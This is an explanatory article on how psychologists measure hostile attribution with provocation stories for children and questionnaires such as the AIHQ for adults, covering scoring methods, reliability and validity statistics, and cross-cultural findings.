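# Measuring hostile attribution with provocation stories and questionnaires

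## Hostile attribution and how a psychological test is judged

Hostile attribution is the judgment that someone who caused a bad outcome meant to do harm. Psychologists have studied it for more than forty years, mostly in children, because children who often make this judgment also tend to be somewhat more aggressive than their classmates. They measure it with short stories about everyday mishaps and, in adults, mostly with questionnaires. Anyone can give the same stories to an AI system, and how much its answers mean depends partly on how well the stories measure hostile attribution in people.

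In a typical story, you are walking to school, wearing your new sneakers for the first time, when a kid named John bumps you from behind and you stumble into a mud puddle. The story comes from the Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Home Interview With Child* (2022), a script that interviewers read aloud to young schoolchildren. Psychologists call such an event an ambiguous provocation, meaning that another person causes something bad to happen to you and the facts given do not settle whether they intended it. A vignette is a short hypothetical story of this kind that respondents imagine happening to them.

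### Separate judgments about the same bump

The interviewer follows the puddle story with two questions, why the child thinks John did it and what the child would do about it. But the bump raises at least five:

- Did he do it on purpose?
- Did he mean to harm you?
- Is he to blame?
- How angry are you?
- What would you do?

Hostile attribution, strictly, is only the judgment that the other person meant harm. It is easy to confuse with blame, anger and retaliation because in the clearest cases they all occur together. A child who thinks another child wanted to hurt him also blames him, gets furious and decides to push him back. In other cases, they don't all occur together. A friend may shove you into a puddle on purpose as a joke, expecting you to laugh. Someone who runs down a crowded sidewalk without looking doesn't intend to hit anyone but still deserves some blame. You can be angry at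 someone for ruining your shoes even when you know he slipped. And a child who is certain that a bump was deliberate may do nothing because the other child is bigger.

Children also often see hostile intent without predicting that they would respond aggressively. In *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context*, Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015) gave ten ambiguous provocations, including the puddle story, to children in nine countries. For each one, the child said whether the other child had acted by accident or on purpose, then picked one of three possible responses. The children saw hostile intent in 38.5% of the episodes. They predicted an aggressive response 19.6% of the time when they saw hostile intent and 3.7% of the time when they saw an accident. With a fivefold difference, the reading of intent is clearly related to the response. Yet about four in five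 hostile readings came with no aggressive response, and nearly a quarter of the aggressive responses followed a benign reading. Each child also gave both answers within a minute or so, and a child who has just said "on purpose" may feel some pull to pick a response that fits.

In *Home Interview with Child*, a technical report on the Duke script, Rains (2002) gives the correlation between the two answers to the puddle story. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1. At 1, two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and at 0, knowing one does not help to predict the other. The correlation was .27 among 355 second-graders from an ordinary sample and .34 among 142 children at high risk of conduct problems. These figures are rough, because the numerical codes place "don't know" answers on the scale, but both are far below 1.

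Researchers ask children different questions, which matters when comparing their results. Dodge and his coauthors counted "on purpose" as hostile, so a child who thought the shove was a prank would be scored as seeing hostility. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, children first said why the other child had caused the harm and then, separately, whether that child was trying to be mean. Kochanska, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Equifinality and multifinality in developmental paths to a hostile mindset*, asked five questions after each story: why the other child did it, whether it was on purpose, how the listener would feel, what the listener would want to do, and what would be a good thing to do. They averaged the hostile answers to all five into one score. A high score in that study could come from a child who sees malice in the stories or from one who sees accidents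 and gets angry anyway.

### What "bias" means here

Hostile attribution bias is a person's tendency to make hostile attributions more often than others do when intent is unclear. In *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited*, Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues (2019) define "hostile intent attribution" in almost the same way.

Orobio de Castro and colleagues (2002), who pooled the earlier studies in a meta-analysis, objected to the word "bias" because it implies an error, and nobody had shown one. The story does not specify what John intended, so no answer is wrong. A child whose classmates do pick on them may even be making a sensible guess that the act was on purpose. Researchers can show only that one child answers "on purpose" more often than another.

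Even "more often than others" depends on who the others are and which stories they heard. In *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment Among Adolescents*, Iselin, DeCoster and colleagues (2025) used ten provocation stories with children of about eleven in Colombia, Italy and the United States, who on average called 43% of the provocations deliberate. The ordinary second-graders in Rains's report gave hostile explanations 67% of the time. They were younger, and some of their eight stories involved other children refusing to let them join in, where an unfriendly motive comes to mind more readily. Because no score on the scale marks a child as unbiased, a child who scored 55% would look suspicious compared with the first sample but rather trusting compared with the second.

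### Where the judgment sits on the way to behavior

Most of this research rests on the social information processing account, which Crick and Dodge set out in its standard form in 1994. Mathieson (2011) lists its six steps: encoding the cues, interpreting them, clarifying one's goals, finding or constructing possible responses, deciding on one, and carrying it out. Hostile attribution belongs to the second step, and most research on aggressive children has concentrated on that step.

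A child who interprets an act as hostile still goes through several more steps before pushing anyone, and a child can also push without making that interpretation. Verhoef, van Dijk and de Castro (2021), in *A Dual-Mode Social-Information-Processing Model to Explain Individual Differences in Children's Aggressive Behavior*, propose that a very agitated child goes straight from noticing a bump to hitting back, without judging intent. If they are right, a calm interview about an imaginary provocation would miss part of what drives aggression, even if its questions were well designed.

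Some recent work instead treats the steps as a single pattern. In *Children's Defensive Mindset*, Dodge (2024) lists hostile attributional biases alongside vigilance for threat, rage and aggressive problem-solving as parts of that pattern. Kochanska and her coauthors followed this idea when they averaged the answers to their five questions. This approach may describe troubled children well, but it gives up the distinction between perceiving hostility and acting on it.

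### Whether a score is consistent

A test score is useful only if it stays roughly the same when conditions that shouldn't matter change, such as the story used, the day of the test, or the person scoring it. Psychologists check each of these separately.

Internal consistency is how far the items of a test agree with one another. The usual figure is Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. In its simplest form, for a test of k items whose answers correlate with one another at r̄ on average,

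alpha = k × r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄).

The eight "why" answers in Rains's ordinary sample correlate at about .22 on average. The formula for alpha gives 8 × .22 / (1 + 7 × .22), or about .69, which matches the value Rains reports. A child's answer to one story only weakly predicts the same child's answer to another, but the sum of eight answers is fairly reliable, because adding items raises alpha even when the individual items are no better.

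Asking nearly the same question twice also raises alpha. In *Capturing mechanisms of change*, children heard four stories and after each one rated both whether the other boy intended to be mean and whether he did it to bother them, which gave an alpha of .83. Iselin and her coauthors used ten different stories with one question each and got alphas of .63 and .57 on two occasions. Some of the agreement in the four-story test comes from pairs of questions that mean nearly the same, so its higher alpha does not by itself show that it is the better test. There is also no fixed minimum for alpha. *Capturing mechanisms of change* accepted anything above .60, a level that Iselin and colleagues describe as slightly below what people usually call adequate.

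Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. A test with a high alpha can still have low test-retest reliability, because a child who had a fight at lunch may give eight suspicious answers that afternoon and eight generous ones the next week. A low correlation over two weeks suggests a noisy test, while a low correlation over three years may just mean that the children have changed.

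Interrater agreement is how closely two people scoring the same written or spoken answers agree. It matters when children explain things in their own words, because someone has to decide whether "he was jealous of my drawing" counts as hostile. Raw percentages can be misleading because scorers will agree on some answers by chance. In the study of young bullies, 15% of the explanations were hostile. Two people who each labeled a random 15% of answers "hostile" would agree on about 75% of them, mostly because both would leave most answers unlabeled. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With 90% raw agreement in this example, kappa would be (.90 − .745) / (1 − .745), or about .61. The kappas in Kochanska's study, which were weighted to count near misses as partial agreement, ranged from .65 to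 .94, so her coders agreed much more closely on some answers than on others.

### Whether a score means what its name says

A measure can be consistent and still wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads ten pounds heavy. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the trait or process it is named for, here a readiness to see harmful intent. No single number can establish it, so researchers check whether the score correlates with other measures of the same thing and does not depend much on something else, such as how talkative a child is or how much the child wants to please the interviewer.

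Kochanska's team, for example, gave the same children cartoon strips in which one character harms another by accident or for unclear reasons. The hostile scores from the stories and the cartoons correlated at .45. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance, or spread, in one set of scores that goes along with the other, which here is about 20%. This is decent evidence that the two measures have something in common, but it is harder to say what, because the story score also included anger and the wish to retaliate, while the cartoon score covered only intent.

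Criterion validity is how well a score predicts something outside the test, which in this field mostly means aggressive behavior. When a child says "on purpose" and then "I'd push him", both answers come from the interview itself, so the figures from Dodge and colleagues on hostile readings and imagined responses are weak evidence of criterion validity. Parent or teacher reports and observations of the child on the playground are better criteria.

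Low consistency weakens the evidence for a test's validity, because random error in either of two measures shrinks the correlation between them. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In Iselin's first wave, the alphas were .63 for the hostile attribution score and .89 for the parent's rating of aggression. If the traits themselves correlated at .30, the scores would correlate at only about .30 × √(.63 × .89), or .22. Iselin and her coauthors conclude that low reliability can hide a real relation but will not create a false one, so they trust their positive findings more than their null ones. That holds for a plain correlation between two measures. But when an analysis also adjusts for other variables, such as earlier aggression, error in measuring those variables leaves the adjustment incomplete and can make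 a predictor look better than it is.

### Correlations and differences between groups

Many studies compare two groups, such as aggressive children and their classmates, and report an effect size d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. In Rains's report, for example, the high-risk children gave hostile explanations 63% of the time and the ordinary sample 67%, with a standard deviation of about 26 points, so d is about 0.15. The high-risk children were slightly less suspicious, which is the opposite of what was expected, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

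To compare studies that report d with studies that report r, one has to convert. For two groups of equal size,

r = d / √(d² + 4).

The 4 comes from squaring half the distance between the two group averages. In units of the standard deviation within each group, the variance within the groups is 1 and the averages are d apart. Each average is therefore d/2 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is d²/4. The share of the total variance that lies between the groups is (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4), which simplifies to d² / (d² + 4), and r is the square root of that share.

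Iselin and her coauthors cite the 2019 meta-analysis for an average link of d = 0.33 between hostile attribution and children's aggression. With equal groups, r = 0.33 / √(0.109 + 4) = 0.33 / 2.03, or about 0.16. Squaring r gives 0.027, so less than 3% of the variance in aggression is associated with hostile attribution. The same d gives a smaller r if the groups are unequal. With one aggressive child for every nine others, r is about 0.10.

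If r is 0.16 and both scores follow a bell curve, about 55 of every hundred children in the more suspicious half are also in the more aggressive half, compared with 45 of every hundred in the less suspicious half. A study of several thousand children would easily detect that difference, but a teacher could not use it to predict which child will start a fight.

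## Provocation stories for children and how they are scored

Most provocation stories for children follow a procedure that the American psychologist Kenneth Dodge developed as a graduate student in the 1970s. The researcher chooses a bad outcome, leaves out whatever would reveal the other child's intent, tells the child to imagine being the victim, asks why it happened, and codes the answer as hostile or not. Researchers have carried out each step differently, and some of these differences change scores by more than the usual gap between aggressive children and their classmates.

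### The studies that set the pattern

In the 1970s many psychologists suspected that aggressive children could not see things from another person's point of view. Dodge says his work began when he used video cameras to show aggressive 12-year-old boys what other children saw during their encounters, and the training did not change the boys' behavior. Perhaps these boys could understand other people well enough but tended to assume hostile intent when they had little evidence.

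Dodge's *Social cognition and children's aggressive behavior* (1980) tested this idea in two ways, with boys of about 7 to 12, half of them highly aggressive according to their teachers and classmates. In one test, each boy worked on a puzzle for a prize, took a break, and heard a recording over an intercom that he took to be a rival looking at his puzzle. Some boys heard the rival say he would mess the puzzle up, some heard him try to help and drop it, and the rest heard only a neutral remark before a crash. Each boy then had a chance to be alone with the rival's puzzle. After the hostile message, 47% of the aggressive boys and 40% of the others retaliated, and after the friendly message nobody did. After the neutral message, 20% of the aggressive boys retaliated, against 7% of the others. The aggressive boys evidently used clear information about intent much as other boys did, and the groups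 differed mainly when that information was missing.

This experiment recorded what the boys did, so Dodge had to infer what they thought, as Patry points out in *Le biais attributionnel d'hostilité chez les enfants agressifs* (1991), a Quebec master's thesis that reviews the early research. In the other test, Dodge asked them directly. The boys imagined a classmate doing something like spilling milk on their lap, explained why he had done it, and said how they would respond. Aggressive boys gave a hostile explanation 25% of the time and the others 17%. Dodge describes the aggressive boys as 50% more likely to see hostility, which is right as a ratio, but the gap is eight percentage points and both groups usually saw an accident. The difference between answers was larger than the difference between groups, with boys planning to retaliate after 60% of their hostile explanations and 26% of their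 benign ones.

Dodge also varied the reputation of the classmate in the story. Boys attributed hostile intent more often when the classmate was known to be aggressive, and according to Patry, this effect grew with age.

Dodge and Frame (1982), in *Social cognitive biases and deficits in aggressive boys*, used four short stories that later researchers borrowed and adapted. Patry reprints them with the scoring. In two stories, the harm is clear. A ball hits you in the back in the schoolyard, or a classmate's milk carton empties down your back in the cafeteria. In the other two, it isn't clear that anything bad has happened. You see a classmate holding the pencil you lost, or the snack you left on a table. The child's explanation of the classmate's behavior scores 2 for malice, 1 for an accident or a lack of ill will, and 0 for a kind intention, such as keeping the pencil safe for you. The child's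 planned reaction scores 2 for retaliation, 1 for doing nothing to the classmate, and 0 for something friendly.

Dodge and Frame also varied the victim, so that some events happened to the boy and others to another child. The aggressive boys saw more hostility than the other boys only when they were the victims. Patry describes this as the difference between a paranoid attitude toward peers and a cynical one. A cynical boy, who believed that kids are mean, would have seen hostility in both versions. This result is the best reason for telling the child "imagine this happens to you", though some later instruments don't do so.

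In a further study, Dodge and Frame watched seven-year-old boys who had not met before play together. The boys who started the most unprovoked attacks were also attacked the most, although they started more attacks than they received. Their suspicion may have partly reflected how other boys actually treated them.

### Writing the story

The early stories described harm to a child's body or belongings and were told mostly to boys. Patry argues that researchers who look only for physical attacks miss much of girls' aggression, such as spreading rumors or making a new friend to get back at an old one. For a study of fifth- and sixth-grade boys and girls, Patry therefore kept the ball and pencil stories and added two about social harm. In one, your best friend has already paired up with somebody else for a class assignment. In the other, two friends whisper as you walk toward them and then burst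 out laughing.

Nicki Crick, who wrote the six-step model with Dodge, made the distinction between instrumental and relational provocations standard from 1995 on. Instrumental provocations harm a child's body or property, while relational provocations harm the child's friendships or standing through exclusion or gossip. Many later sets mix the two. A single average over such a set can hide a child who rarely sees hostility in instrumental provocations, such as spilled milk, but often sees it in relational ones, such as whispering. Researchers who want to identify such children have to score the two kinds separately.

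Once the writer has chosen the harm, they have to remove cues to intent, such as a smirk, an apology or a quarrel the day before, and use a verb like "bumps" instead of "shoves". Pictures need the same care, because a detail as small as the angle of an eyebrow could suggest intent. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, the interviewers showed three line drawings with each story.

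The identity of the other child is also a cue. In *Social Information Processing in Child Psychiatric Populations*, Milich and Dodge (1984) had each boy name two classmates who were mean, bossy or liked to hit, and then put those two into the stories. In Patry's set, the provoker is always a friend. We learn more about a boy when he thinks a friend took his pencil on purpose than when he thinks the class bully did, because he may just be using what he knows about the bully.

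Even stories that look equally ambiguous on paper can get very different answers. Patry found no difference in hostile attribution between 45 aggressive, unpopular children and 44 popular children who were not aggressive, and wondered afterward whether the stories had really been ambiguous. The individual scores at the back of the thesis give that doubt some support. About one child in ten saw hostility in the ball story, about a quarter in the friend's choice of partner, nearly half in the whispering, and more than half in the missing pencil. A story that nearly all children read as an accident does little to separate suspicious children from trusting ones. A researcher could also change a group's average a great deal by using the pencil story instead of the ball story.

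### Asking the question and coding the answer

Dodge originally asked an open question about why the other child did it. This doesn't suggest an answer, but children's replies are often hard to classify. In the study of young bullies, with Dutch children aged four to nine, coders classified 58% of the explanations as benign and 15% as hostile. The other 27% were unclear because the child gave both kinds of reason, merely remarked on the story, or didn't answer. When a reply was vague, interviewers asked a follow-up question, such as whether the girl tried to ruin the child's drawing or did not pay attention. They needed to do this for more than a third of the answers. Patry instead gave mixed answers their own code, one step below fully hostile.

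A forced choice between "on purpose" and "by accident" is quick and needs no coders, but it treats every deliberate act as hostile. This is a minor problem in a story about spilled milk but a larger one in a story about whispering, because people whisper deliberately even when they mean no harm.

Some researchers have the child choose from a list of reasons. Hartmann, Ueno and Schwenck (2020), in *Attributional and attentional bias in children with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits*, adapted ten stories from a measure by Crick and Dodge. After each story, the child chose among four explanations on a screen, two hostile and two benign, shown in random order. The child then said whether the other child meant to be mean, and rated how angry he or she would feel. A list lets the researcher separate malice from mere intention, but it may suggest a motive the child would not have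 thought of. Hartmann and colleagues gave one point for each hostile answer to the first two questions. They report a range of 0 to 10, although two questions on each of ten stories allow a maximum of 20, so it is unclear how to compare a child's score with scores from other studies.

Children can also rate intent, for example from 1 for "surely not mean" to 10 for "surely mean". Unlike yes-or-no answers, ratings show how sure a child is. But they are also affected by habits unrelated to hostility, because some children tend to choose the ends of a scale and others the middle.

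Suppose a girl called Maya hears six stories and answers in each of these ways except the list of reasons.

| Story | Maya's own explanation | Code | On purpose? | Mean? | Rating, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ball hits her in the back | "He threw it too hard." | benign | no | no | 2 |
| A girl spills milk on her | "She tripped." | benign | no | no | 1 |
| A boy has her lost pencil | "He stole it to annoy me." | hostile | yes | yes | 9 |
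| A boy ruins her drawing | "I don't know." | unclear | no | no | 5 |
| Her best friend has another partner | "They'd already agreed on it." | benign | yes | no | 3 |
| Two friends whisper and laugh | "They were making fun of me, or telling a joke." | unclear | yes | yes | 7 |

The most common score is the proportion of hostile answers. Maya gave one hostile answer in six on the open question, or 17%. If the researcher drops her two unclear answers, the score is one in four, or 25%. Her score is 33% on the question about being mean and 50% on the choice between purpose and accident. Her average rating is 4.5, a little below the middle of the scale. Maya's beliefs about the six events are the same throughout, but she looks trusting or fairly suspicious depending on the column.

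Another scoring method subtracts the number of benign answers from the number of hostile ones. On the open question Maya gets 1 − 3 = −2. A boy who gave one hostile and five benign explanations would have the same 17% as Maya, but his difference score would be 1 − 5 = −4. The difference score therefore counts her hesitation as a sign of some suspicion, while the proportion of all answers treats "I don't know" the same as "it was an accident". Which method is better depends on why children hesitate, and a shy child may hesitate for reasons unrelated to the story.

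The two methods are equivalent with a forced choice. If a child hears n stories and gives H hostile answers, the other n − H answers must be benign, so the difference is H − (n − H) = 2H − n. This ranks children in the same order as H. On the question of purpose, Maya's three hostile answers out of six give a difference of 0, which is equivalent to 50% hostile answers.

In Dodge and Frame's 2-1-0 code, kind explanations cancel hostile ones. Over four stories, a child who sees one theft, one favor and two accidents scores 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4, the same as a child who sees four accidents and makes no hostile attribution.

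### What the format does to real scores

Milich and Dodge compared 24 boys from a psychiatric clinic, all both hyperactive and aggressive, with 60 boys who had been classmates of the clinic's patients. After each of four stories, the boys explained the other child's behavior in their own words and also answered a forced choice such as "on purpose" or "by accident". The clinic boys gave more hostile explanations on the open question, but the two groups did not differ on the forced choice. The clinic boys were also more aggressive when they described freely how they would respond, but the groups were again similar when they picked a punishment from a set of options.

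Milich and Dodge suggest that these boys think of a hostile explanation first, and that the bias disappears once somebody mentions that it could have been an accident. They propose a treatment in which adults make benign explanations easier for such children to think of. If they are right, an open question measures which explanation a child thinks of first, and a forced choice measures which one the child finds more plausible when offered both.

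The hypothesis is good, but the evidence for it is thin. On the open question, the raw averages of the clinic boys and their classmates differ by only about 0.28 standard deviations, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The difference became significant when Milich and Dodge adjusted for intelligence, on which the clinic boys averaged 94 and the classmates 110. On the forced choice, the clinic boys' raw average was slightly less hostile than their classmates'. Hartmann and colleagues, who used only closed questions about intent, found no difference in hostile attribution between 50 children with conduct problems and 50 others. That fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, because they asked no open question for comparison.

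Closed questions also seem to raise the number of hostile answers, at least from young children. In the Dutch study, only 15% of the free explanations were hostile. The final score, which also included the follow-up choices and a separate question about whether the other child was being mean, averaged .29 among children who were neither bullies nor victims and .45 among bullies. Some of the increase must come from forcing unclear answers into hostile or non-hostile categories. This does not conflict with Milich and Dodge's result, since closed questions can increase hostile answers in every group and still shrink the gap between groups.

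### Ten stories in nine countries

The ten stories that Dodge and his coauthors used in nine countries come from the Parenting Across Cultures study, which gave them to 1,299 children from 12 cultural groups. Iselin and colleagues, who used part of this sample, describe a simple scoring rule. "By accident" counts as 0, "on purpose" counts as 1, and the child's score is the average, so .40 means four hostile answers out of ten.

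According to a short description of the instrument in the Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Hostile Attribution Bias Scale for Children*, interviewers asked the children why each event had happened, which sounds like an open question. The research papers differ on this point and are more specific, so the children probably had to choose whether the event happened on purpose or by accident. Anyone who wants to repeat the study needs to know which format was used, because it can affect the results considerably.

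Dodge reports that rates of hostile attribution varied widely by place. Children made hostile attributions 17% of the time in Jinan, China, 29% in Manila, and 31% in the Swedish towns of Trollhättan and Vänersborg. The rate was 46% in Naples, 48% among African American children in Durham, North Carolina, and 54% in Zarqa, Jordan. The 37-point gap between Jinan and Zarqa is more than four times the eight-point gap between aggressive and other boys in 1980.

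Dodge suggests that some communities teach children to take offense and defend themselves. He cites a study of anthropological records from 186 societies, where adults who pressed children to fight back also tended to have more aggressive children, but the study did not measure how children read intent. The gaps could also come from the stories. Iselin and her coauthors had translators put the questions into Spanish and Italian and back again, and flag wording that didn't carry over. This catches a bad translation, but it can't ensure that being bumped into a puddle is equally ordinary, or equally likely to be deliberate, in Jinan and in Zarqa.

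### Interviews with younger children

For children who can't yet read well, an interviewer tells the stories aloud. In 1987 Dodge, John Bates and Gregory Pettit began to follow 585 children in Tennessee and Indiana from the summer before kindergarten. Interviewers visited the children at home every summer with provocation stories, and the researchers could average each child's answers over several years to reduce the effect of a single bad day. The *Home Interview With Child*, the source of the puddle story, works in much the same way.

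Some preschool versions replace the children in the stories with animals. Perrone, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, used an interview with illustrated stories about bear cubs. Earlier researchers had given several of these stories to a few hundred children at most. Perrone and colleagues interviewed more than 3,500 four-year-olds in the Brazilian city of Pelotas and had time for only one story.

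In that story, two bears are playing with blocks when a third, Maria, asks to join in. One of them refuses because the teacher has said that only two can play. The interviewer asks whether the bear who refused is mean or not mean, and "mean" counts as a hostile attribution. Next, the child says what he or she would do in Maria's place. Finally, the child judges three things Maria might do: ask to play later, mess up the blocks, or cry. For each, the child says whether it is a good thing to do, whether the other children would like someone who did it, and whether they would then let that person play. These nine judgments make up a separate score for social competence.

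Of the children who answered the first question, 70.5% called the bear mean, but only 12.9% of those who answered the second proposed something aggressive. Perrone and colleagues offer two explanations for the high rate of hostile attribution. Very young children may see hostility almost everywhere and mostly grow out of it, as Dodge has argued. Alternatively, the closed question may have led children to say "mean", where an open question would have drawn milder answers. The study cannot separate these explanations because every child was four and heard the same question. Poor understanding of language is a less likely reason, since the children with the best language scores called the bear mean about as often as those with the worst (69.7% against 71.4%).

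The story itself may also have contributed. The bear refuses on purpose and gives a reason, so the only ambiguity is whether that reason is sincere. A child can find the refusal unkind without thinking that the bear wanted to hurt Maria. The question about meanness also concerns somebody else's misfortune, and Dodge and Frame's aggressive boys showed no special suspicion when the misfortune was somebody else's. With only one story, a child can score only 0 or 1, so seven in ten of these children share the highest possible score, whether they distrust everyone or just felt sorry for Maria.

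## Questionnaires for adults

Adults can read stories and write their answers on their own, so researchers usually give them questionnaires instead of interviews. Some are event-based tests, in which respondents read about specific incidents, such as a stranger cutting in line, and say how they interpret each one. Others are trait inventories, in which respondents say how well general statements about their temper or their trust in people describe them. Researchers often call both kinds of score "hostility", but only event-based tests involve judging someone's intent in a particular case.

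### The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire

The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ), one of the most widely used event-based tests, came out of research on paranoia. Combs, Penn and colleagues (2007), in *The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ)*, wanted to measure how readily people perceive hostility where there is none, which they consider a core feature of paranoia. Respondents to an older questionnaire in the field read about events, such as a friend refusing to talk to them, and decided whether the main cause was something about themselves, the friend or the circumstances. This was not suited to measuring perceived hostility, because someone who chose the friend might have meant that she was cruel or just that she was tired. Combs and colleagues therefore modeled their test on the ones for children, with some early advice from Kenneth Dodge.

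Two of the researchers wrote 25 short vignettes with bad outcomes, and 200 students rated each one from 1 (accidental) to 7 (intentional), with 4 meaning uncertain. The team kept the five highest-rated vignettes as intentional, the five lowest-rated as accidental, and the five closest to 4 as ambiguous. The ambiguous vignettes averaged between 3.89 and 4.23, while every intentional one averaged at least 6.25 and every accidental one at most 2.22.

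Checking a vignette's ambiguity with average ratings is better than assuming it, but an average doesn't show how much the raters disagree. A vignette can average 4 because nearly every student is unsure, or because half are certain it was an accident and half are certain it was deliberate. Combs and colleagues report only the averages, so some of their ambiguous vignettes may seem clear to each reader but divide readers as a group.

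*The Taste of Aggression* (Kastner, 2012), a master's thesis on psychopathy and aggression in college students, reprints the questionnaire. The vignettes are not labeled as intentional, accidental or ambiguous, but most are easy to sort. In the intentional ones, someone jumps ahead of you in a grocery line, saying "I'm in a rush", or your neighbors turn their music back up fifteen minutes after you complained. In the accidental ones, a friend slips on the ice and knocks you over, or a car swerves to avoid a cat and splashes you. In the ambiguous ones, a new co-worker walks past you on the street without saying hello, or you arrive for an appointment with an important person who has taken the day off.

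As in the children's tests, an act can be intentional without being hostile. The 200 students rated only whether the acts were intentional, so the intentional vignettes mix selfishness, rudeness and perhaps some malice.

### From one answer to a score

In another vignette, you walk past some teenagers at a mall and hear them start to laugh. Suppose a respondent called Dana imagines this happening to her. She first writes down the "real reason" for the laughter: "They were making fun of my clothes." Next she rates whether the teenagers did it on purpose, from 1 ("definitely no") to 6 ("definitely yes"), and circles 5. On scales from 1 to 5, she rates her anger as 3 and how much she blames the teenagers as 4. Finally she writes what she would do: "I'd ask them what was so funny." She can't skip this question, because the instructions rule out "I don't know" as an answer.

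Two trained raters then score each of her written answers from 1 to 5. The criteria below are from *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025), and the example answers to the teenager vignette are invented.

| Score | Hostility: why did they laugh? | Aggression: what would you do? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By accident: "One of them told a joke." | Nothing: "Keep walking." |
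| 2 | Left to the rater | Ask why: "Ask what was so funny." |
| 3 | On purpose to some degree, but not to harm: "My hat looked silly to them." | Object: "Tell them not to do that again." |
| 4 | Left to the rater | Yell: "Scream at them." |
| 5 | On purpose and to harm: "They wanted to humiliate me." | Retaliate physically: "Shove one of them." |

Dana's plan to ask what was so funny gets a 2 for aggression. Her explanation is harder to score because she thinks the teenagers were mocking her but doesn't say whether they wanted her to suffer. One rater might give it a 3 and the other a 4, which would average 3.5.

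Combs and colleagues average a person's own ratings of intent, anger and blame into a blame score, because the three ratings rose and fell closely together. For this vignette, Dana's score is (5 + 3 + 4) / 3 = 4. The researchers then average the scores for the five vignettes of the same type. If Dana scores 3, 2, 3 and 2 on the other ambiguous vignettes, her ambiguous blame score is 14 / 5, or 2.8. The 322 students in the original study averaged 3.0, so Dana's score looks ordinary.

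Like the combined score in Kochanska's study of children, the blame score can be high without any suspicion. One respondent might be sure that the co-worker who doesn't say hello didn't notice him, but still be furious and blame her for it. If he rates intent 1, anger 5 and blame 4, his score is 3.3. Another might be sure that she snubbed him on purpose, but shrug it off. His ratings of 6, 1 and 2 give a lower score, 3.0, even though only he saw bad intent. The raters' hostility score is closer to hostile attribution in the strict sense, but Combs and colleagues found the blame score more useful for studying paranoia. Other researchers report intent, anger and blame separately, so "the AIHQ score" can mean different things in different papers.

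The hostility score depends on the raters as well as the respondents. The students in the original study averaged 2.5 on the ambiguous vignettes and 3.5 on the intentional ones. In part of the data that Lyu and colleagues used, adults without brain injuries averaged 1.7 and 2.4. These adults may have been less suspicious than the students, or their raters may have been less willing to give high scores.

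The wording could also raise scores. Asking for the "real reason" suggests that the obvious explanation is false. The next question is whether the teenagers "did this to you" on purpose, which presupposes that Dana was their target when she may not have been. A respondent who thinks they were laughing at a joke can still circle "definitely no".

The people in the vignettes include friends, strangers, co-workers and authority figures, and answers can vary with the relationship. Lyu and colleagues cite a cross-cultural comparison in which Polish respondents saw less hostility in close friends, Americans saw more in acquaintances and strangers, and Japanese respondents saw more in new co-workers.

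Reading and rating hundreds of written answers takes a long time. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained two language models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the smaller Flan-T5-Large, on half of the answers from 170 adults, 85 of them with brain injuries. On the other half, the models agreed with the human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Agreement was lower for a group of students whose answers different people had rated, which suggests the models had partly learned the habits of one pair of raters.

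### Longer stories and ready-made explanations

The Epps scenarios, which psychologists first tried on college students in the 1990s, need no raters. Of the 21 scenarios, seven are benign, seven ambiguous and seven hostile. After each one, respondents rate on nine-point scales how intentional, hostile and blameworthy the other person's act was, and how angry it would make them. Because intent and hostility have separate scales, respondents can rate a prank as intentional without rating it as hostile. Respondents do not say what they would do, so the test has no counterpart to the AIHQ's aggression score.

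The Epps scenarios are also much longer than the AIHQ vignettes. Neumann, Sander and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Negative Attributions in Persons with Brain Injury*, gave both tests to 85 adults with traumatic brain injuries. The typical Epps scenario has 104 words, compared with 23 for the typical AIHQ vignette. The Epps test usually took about 29 minutes and the AIHQ 18. A longer story can describe a situation more fully, so respondents have less to make up. But they also have more to remember while they answer, and Neumann and colleagues point out that this may be hard for some people with brain injuries.

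The American psychiatrist Emil Coccaro and his coworkers designed a questionnaire for comparing healthy adults with patients who have outbursts of impulsive aggression. Respondents read eight vignettes and rate how likely several ready-made explanations are. Johansson, Rötkönen and Jern (2020), in *Is the association between childhood maltreatment and aggressive behavior mediated*, used it with 2,167 Finnish women, all of them twins or sisters of twins. In one vignette, somebody bumps your arm and you spill your coffee. The four explanations are that this person

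- wanted to burn you with the hot coffee (hostile)
- wanted to make you look bad to the customer (indirectly hostile)
- was focused on the meeting (instrumental, meaning that the person was pursuing some other aim)
- did it by accident (benign).

Respondents rate each explanation from 1 ("not likely at all") to 4 ("very likely"). The hostile attribution score is the average rating of the hostile and indirectly hostile explanations across all eight vignettes.

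The test is quick to score and, like the lists of reasons in some children's tests, separates malice from mere intention. However, the ratings of the other two explanations don't count toward the score. Suppose two women each give both hostile explanations a 2, but one gives the accident a 4 and the other gives it a 1. They get the same hostile attribution score, although the first is fairly sure it was an accident and the second has almost ruled that out.

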